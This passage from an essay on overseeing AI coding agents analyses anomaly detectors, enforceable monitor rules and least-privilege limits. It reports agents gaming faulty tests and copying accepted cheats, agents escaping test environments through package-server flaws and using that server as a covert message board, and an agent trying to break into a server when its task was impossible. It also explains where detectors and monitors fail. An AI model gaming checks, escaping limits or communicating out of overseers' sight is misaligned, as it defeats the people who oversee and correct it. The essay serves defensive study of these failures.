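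Updates change harmless habits as well. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.6 used a command for fetching selected lines in 6.9% of its file reads, and Opus 5 in 57.7%. GPT-5.4 took 24.4 actions per task on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol took 12.8. An operator who chooses when to update can build a new baseline before doing so. That isn't always possible with a hosted model, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the version, load and routing behind a model's name can change at any time.

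### Agents that influence one another

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads. Agents solved programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could honestly submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass it, against their instructions.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Much of this effect came from the word "accepted". Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised the number of cheaters from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

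Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats then cheated too. A blocking monitor could have the same problem if other agents can read about the actions it blocked.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, while other planted agents were honest. When the honest ones stayed silent, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the next round and 30% did three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents kept the later figure at 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw are good evidence that the neighbours caused this difference, though the comparison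 alone can't prove it.

The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate test, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation. Fresh agents given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. Starting a new session therefore removed most of the influence.

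These findings cover one kind of cheating on one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Open software has similar conditions, though, because agents read code that other agents wrote, and a merged pull request is clearly marked as accepted. If a maintainer merges an update that passes only because an agent weakened a test, other agents may follow its example.

### Baselines and peer groups

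In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why anomaly detection based on machine learning had rarely worked outside the laboratory. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but an intrusion detector has to recognise things it has never seen. It must therefore assume that its training data cover normal activity and treat anything else as suspicious. Network traffic was too varied for that assumption to hold, and agents' behaviour may be even more varied.

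Attacks are harder to detect when an agent's behaviour varies more. Suppose the dependency agent averages 35 actions per update, with a standard deviation of 5, and that the counts follow a bell curve. A detector that flags sessions of more than 45 actions will flag 2.3% of uncompromised sessions. If following an injected instruction adds ten actions, the detector will catch half of the compromised sessions. If the standard deviation is 10 instead, the operator has to raise the threshold to 55 to keep the same false positive rate, and the detector will catch only 16% of the compromised sessions.

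An update causes the opposite problem. If a new setting adds ten actions to every honest session and the standard deviation is still 5, the detector flags half of those sessions. Changes this large do happen. A higher reasoning setting added about 19 actions to GPT-5.5's average task. At any threshold, the detector misses harmful behaviour that falls within the normal range.

Detectors that read the content of tool calls avoid some of this, but they also depend on past data, and Zavrak's detector became less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. Such a detector is still useful for deciding which sessions to review first, but it is a weak basis for stopping an agent automatically, especially when most alerts are false.

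Yagubyan suggests checking only the first two tool calls against a reference run, because 60% of the differences between runs began there. This would take few resources, but it mainly finds ordinary variation. The dependency agent's first two calls read the dependency list and the release notes. In the parser example, both would look normal, and the harm came at the fourth call.

Comparing an agent with its peers handles model updates fairly well. If a vendor changes a popular model, every agent using it shifts at once, and none stands out. For the same reason, peer comparison fails when many agents go wrong together, as in the earlier example of injected release notes. A detector that flagged any behaviour shown by fewer than one in 20 agents would have caught the single cheater in Vaid's networks in the first round, but by the second round cheating would have been too common to flag. A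 code host that tracked the whole group over time would see the sudden change, but it would still have to work out whether an update or a bad example had caused it.

### What a monitor can enforce during a run

A monitor can enforce a fixed rule without predicting what the agent will do. If it blocks every call that publishes a package, it does so whether the agent makes that call on the first run or the thousandth. But a monitor can enforce only some rules this way.

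Fred Schneider worked out this limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) for monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such monitors can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point in a finite run and nothing afterwards can put it right. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. "Never publish after reading text by strangers" is one, because the monitor can check at the moment of publishing whether the agent has read such text.

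A monitor cannot enforce the rule "The agent eventually restores any test it disables." However long a test has been missing, the agent might restore it in the next step, so the monitor can never establish that the agent has broken the rule and intervene. The maintainers can fix this by adding a deadline, such as requiring the agent to restore every disabled test before it opens a pull request.

Rules about influence are more difficult. The maintainers might want a rule that text by strangers must not affect which packages the agent adds. No single run can reveal a violation, because the rule compares what the agent did with what it would have done after reading something else. Resampling can test this roughly afterwards, but runs also differ by chance, so a confident answer takes many reruns. SEAgent, described earlier, instead enforces a stricter rule that blocks sensitive actions after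 untrusted text has arrived, whether or not the text had any influence. This strictness led to its false alarms over Wikipedia.

The monitor must also be able to observe the step that breaks the rule, which it could not do with the parser's install script. If the monitor uses a language model to judge whether an action is in scope, its judgments can also vary with chance and wording, so it can add to the unpredictability it is supposed to control.

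### Combinations nobody rated

A risk tier rates one kind of action at a time. With ten kinds of action, the maintainers can rate all ten and perhaps think through the 45 possible pairs, but there are a million possible sequences of six actions. Most conventional programs, like the mail program that Forrest and colleagues studied, use a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so an analyst can check the ones that occur. An agent may use a sequence that has never been tried.

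OpenAI's message board arose from such a combination. Permission to install packages sounds low-risk, but the agents all had the same credentials for the package server, so one could leave a file for another to read. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to start using the server this way. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into routes that people miss when they assess each one separately.

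Elastic least privilege, the pricing scheme described earlier, charges more as a session gets closer to a forbidden combination, but someone must have listed that combination beforehand. Meta's Rule of Two uses broader categories. It considers only three properties of a session, so it also covers sequences that nobody has imagined. However, it misses harm that needs only two of those properties, and it would have missed the message board unless someone had recognised the package server as a way to communicate.

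### Whether privilege limits make prediction unnecessary

A defender of least privilege could reply that none of this matters much. If the publishing token doesn't exist, the agent can't publish, whatever it wants and however strangely it behaves. In symbols, let R be the set of actions an agent can actually carry out. Then

worst possible harm = the largest harm of any sequence of actions in R

This formula contains no probability, so the operator doesn't need to know how likely any action is, an advantage that baselines and model-based monitors lack. The argument is good, and Anthropic's experience supports it. The company believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

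But they weren't isolated, and OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package server. In both cases the set of actions on paper was much smaller than R. The guarantee holds only if the operator knows every route to a resource and the enforcement works on all of them.

This assumption is less safe when agents are unpredictable. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap during a task. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one agent finds it across the 898 tasks in OpenAI's hacking test is 1 − 0.999⁸⁹⁸, or 59%. If agents can leave notes for one another, one agent's discovery may let all of them use the gap. OpenAI concluded that no single control is fully reliable and that operators need several independent ones. Three independent limits that each fail once in 100 runs would all fail in the same run once in a million. But if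 all three depend on the same package server, one flaw could defeat them all.

To set the limits, the operator also has to make a prediction, in this case about what the task will need. Limits that are too strict can make the task impossible, and agents given impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to complete them. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents but had no internet access, so it tried to break into the package server to get them.

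Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail may help. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end a broken task without penalty by running a command and giving a reason. In reruns that started when its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. In reruns that started later, after it had begun to treat its surroundings as possibly unreal, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to abort its task, but the command did not work. For the dependency agent, the equivalent is a working "could not update" result that a maintainer will read and not count against the agent.

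Limits also do not prevent harm from the actions they permit. An agent that can only open pull requests can still open bad ones in hundreds of projects. But these are much less serious than a bad release, which the limit prevents, and for most maintainers that is reason enough to prioritize limits over any detector.

### Whether narrow tasks make agents predictable

The opposite reply is that operators create most of the unpredictability themselves by setting vague and ambitious tasks, and there is decent evidence for this. Yagubyan's agents scored 0.72 for consistent inputs on clearly specified tasks and 0.52 on deliberately vague ones. That gap was larger than any reliable difference between models. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that results varied most on complex tasks across several business applications and least on simple tasks in one. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved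 moderately on structured customer-service work but hardly at all on open-ended research tasks.

A narrow task doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The flight-delay experiment was about as narrow as agent work gets, with a single program, written rules and no outsiders, yet 3.2% of runs broke the rules. Mehta found that agents were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of questions, so an agent that behaves consistently may still be wrong. The dependency agent's task is also narrow, but strangers write the release notes and code it handles.

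Making an agent more predictable can also make it less useful. At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's success rate in one setup fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, although another model's rate did not fall. Mehta tried accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. For three of the four models, accuracy rose from between 74% and 82% to between 87% and 88%, but they then answered only 54% to 62% of the questions and used three times as much computing. The fourth model barely improved. If the maintainers used this method, many updates would have to wait for a person, and an error that all three runs shared would still get through.

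Giving agents more reasoning is another option, but the evidence is mixed. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that seven identical runs of Claude Opus 4.6 produced software with 10 to 17 source files, and that higher effort narrowed the spread. At OpenAI, however, agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Both findings may hold, because extra reasoning probably helps an agent settle on a sensible design when the task is feasible and gives it more time to look for a way around the rules when it is not.

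Dependabot can handle the library's simple updates without a language model, so the agent would get only the updates that break a test. The agent saves the maintainers the most work on these updates, but it is also most likely to do something unexpected on them. Handling easy updates without problems would therefore be a poor reason to give it more access for the hard ones.
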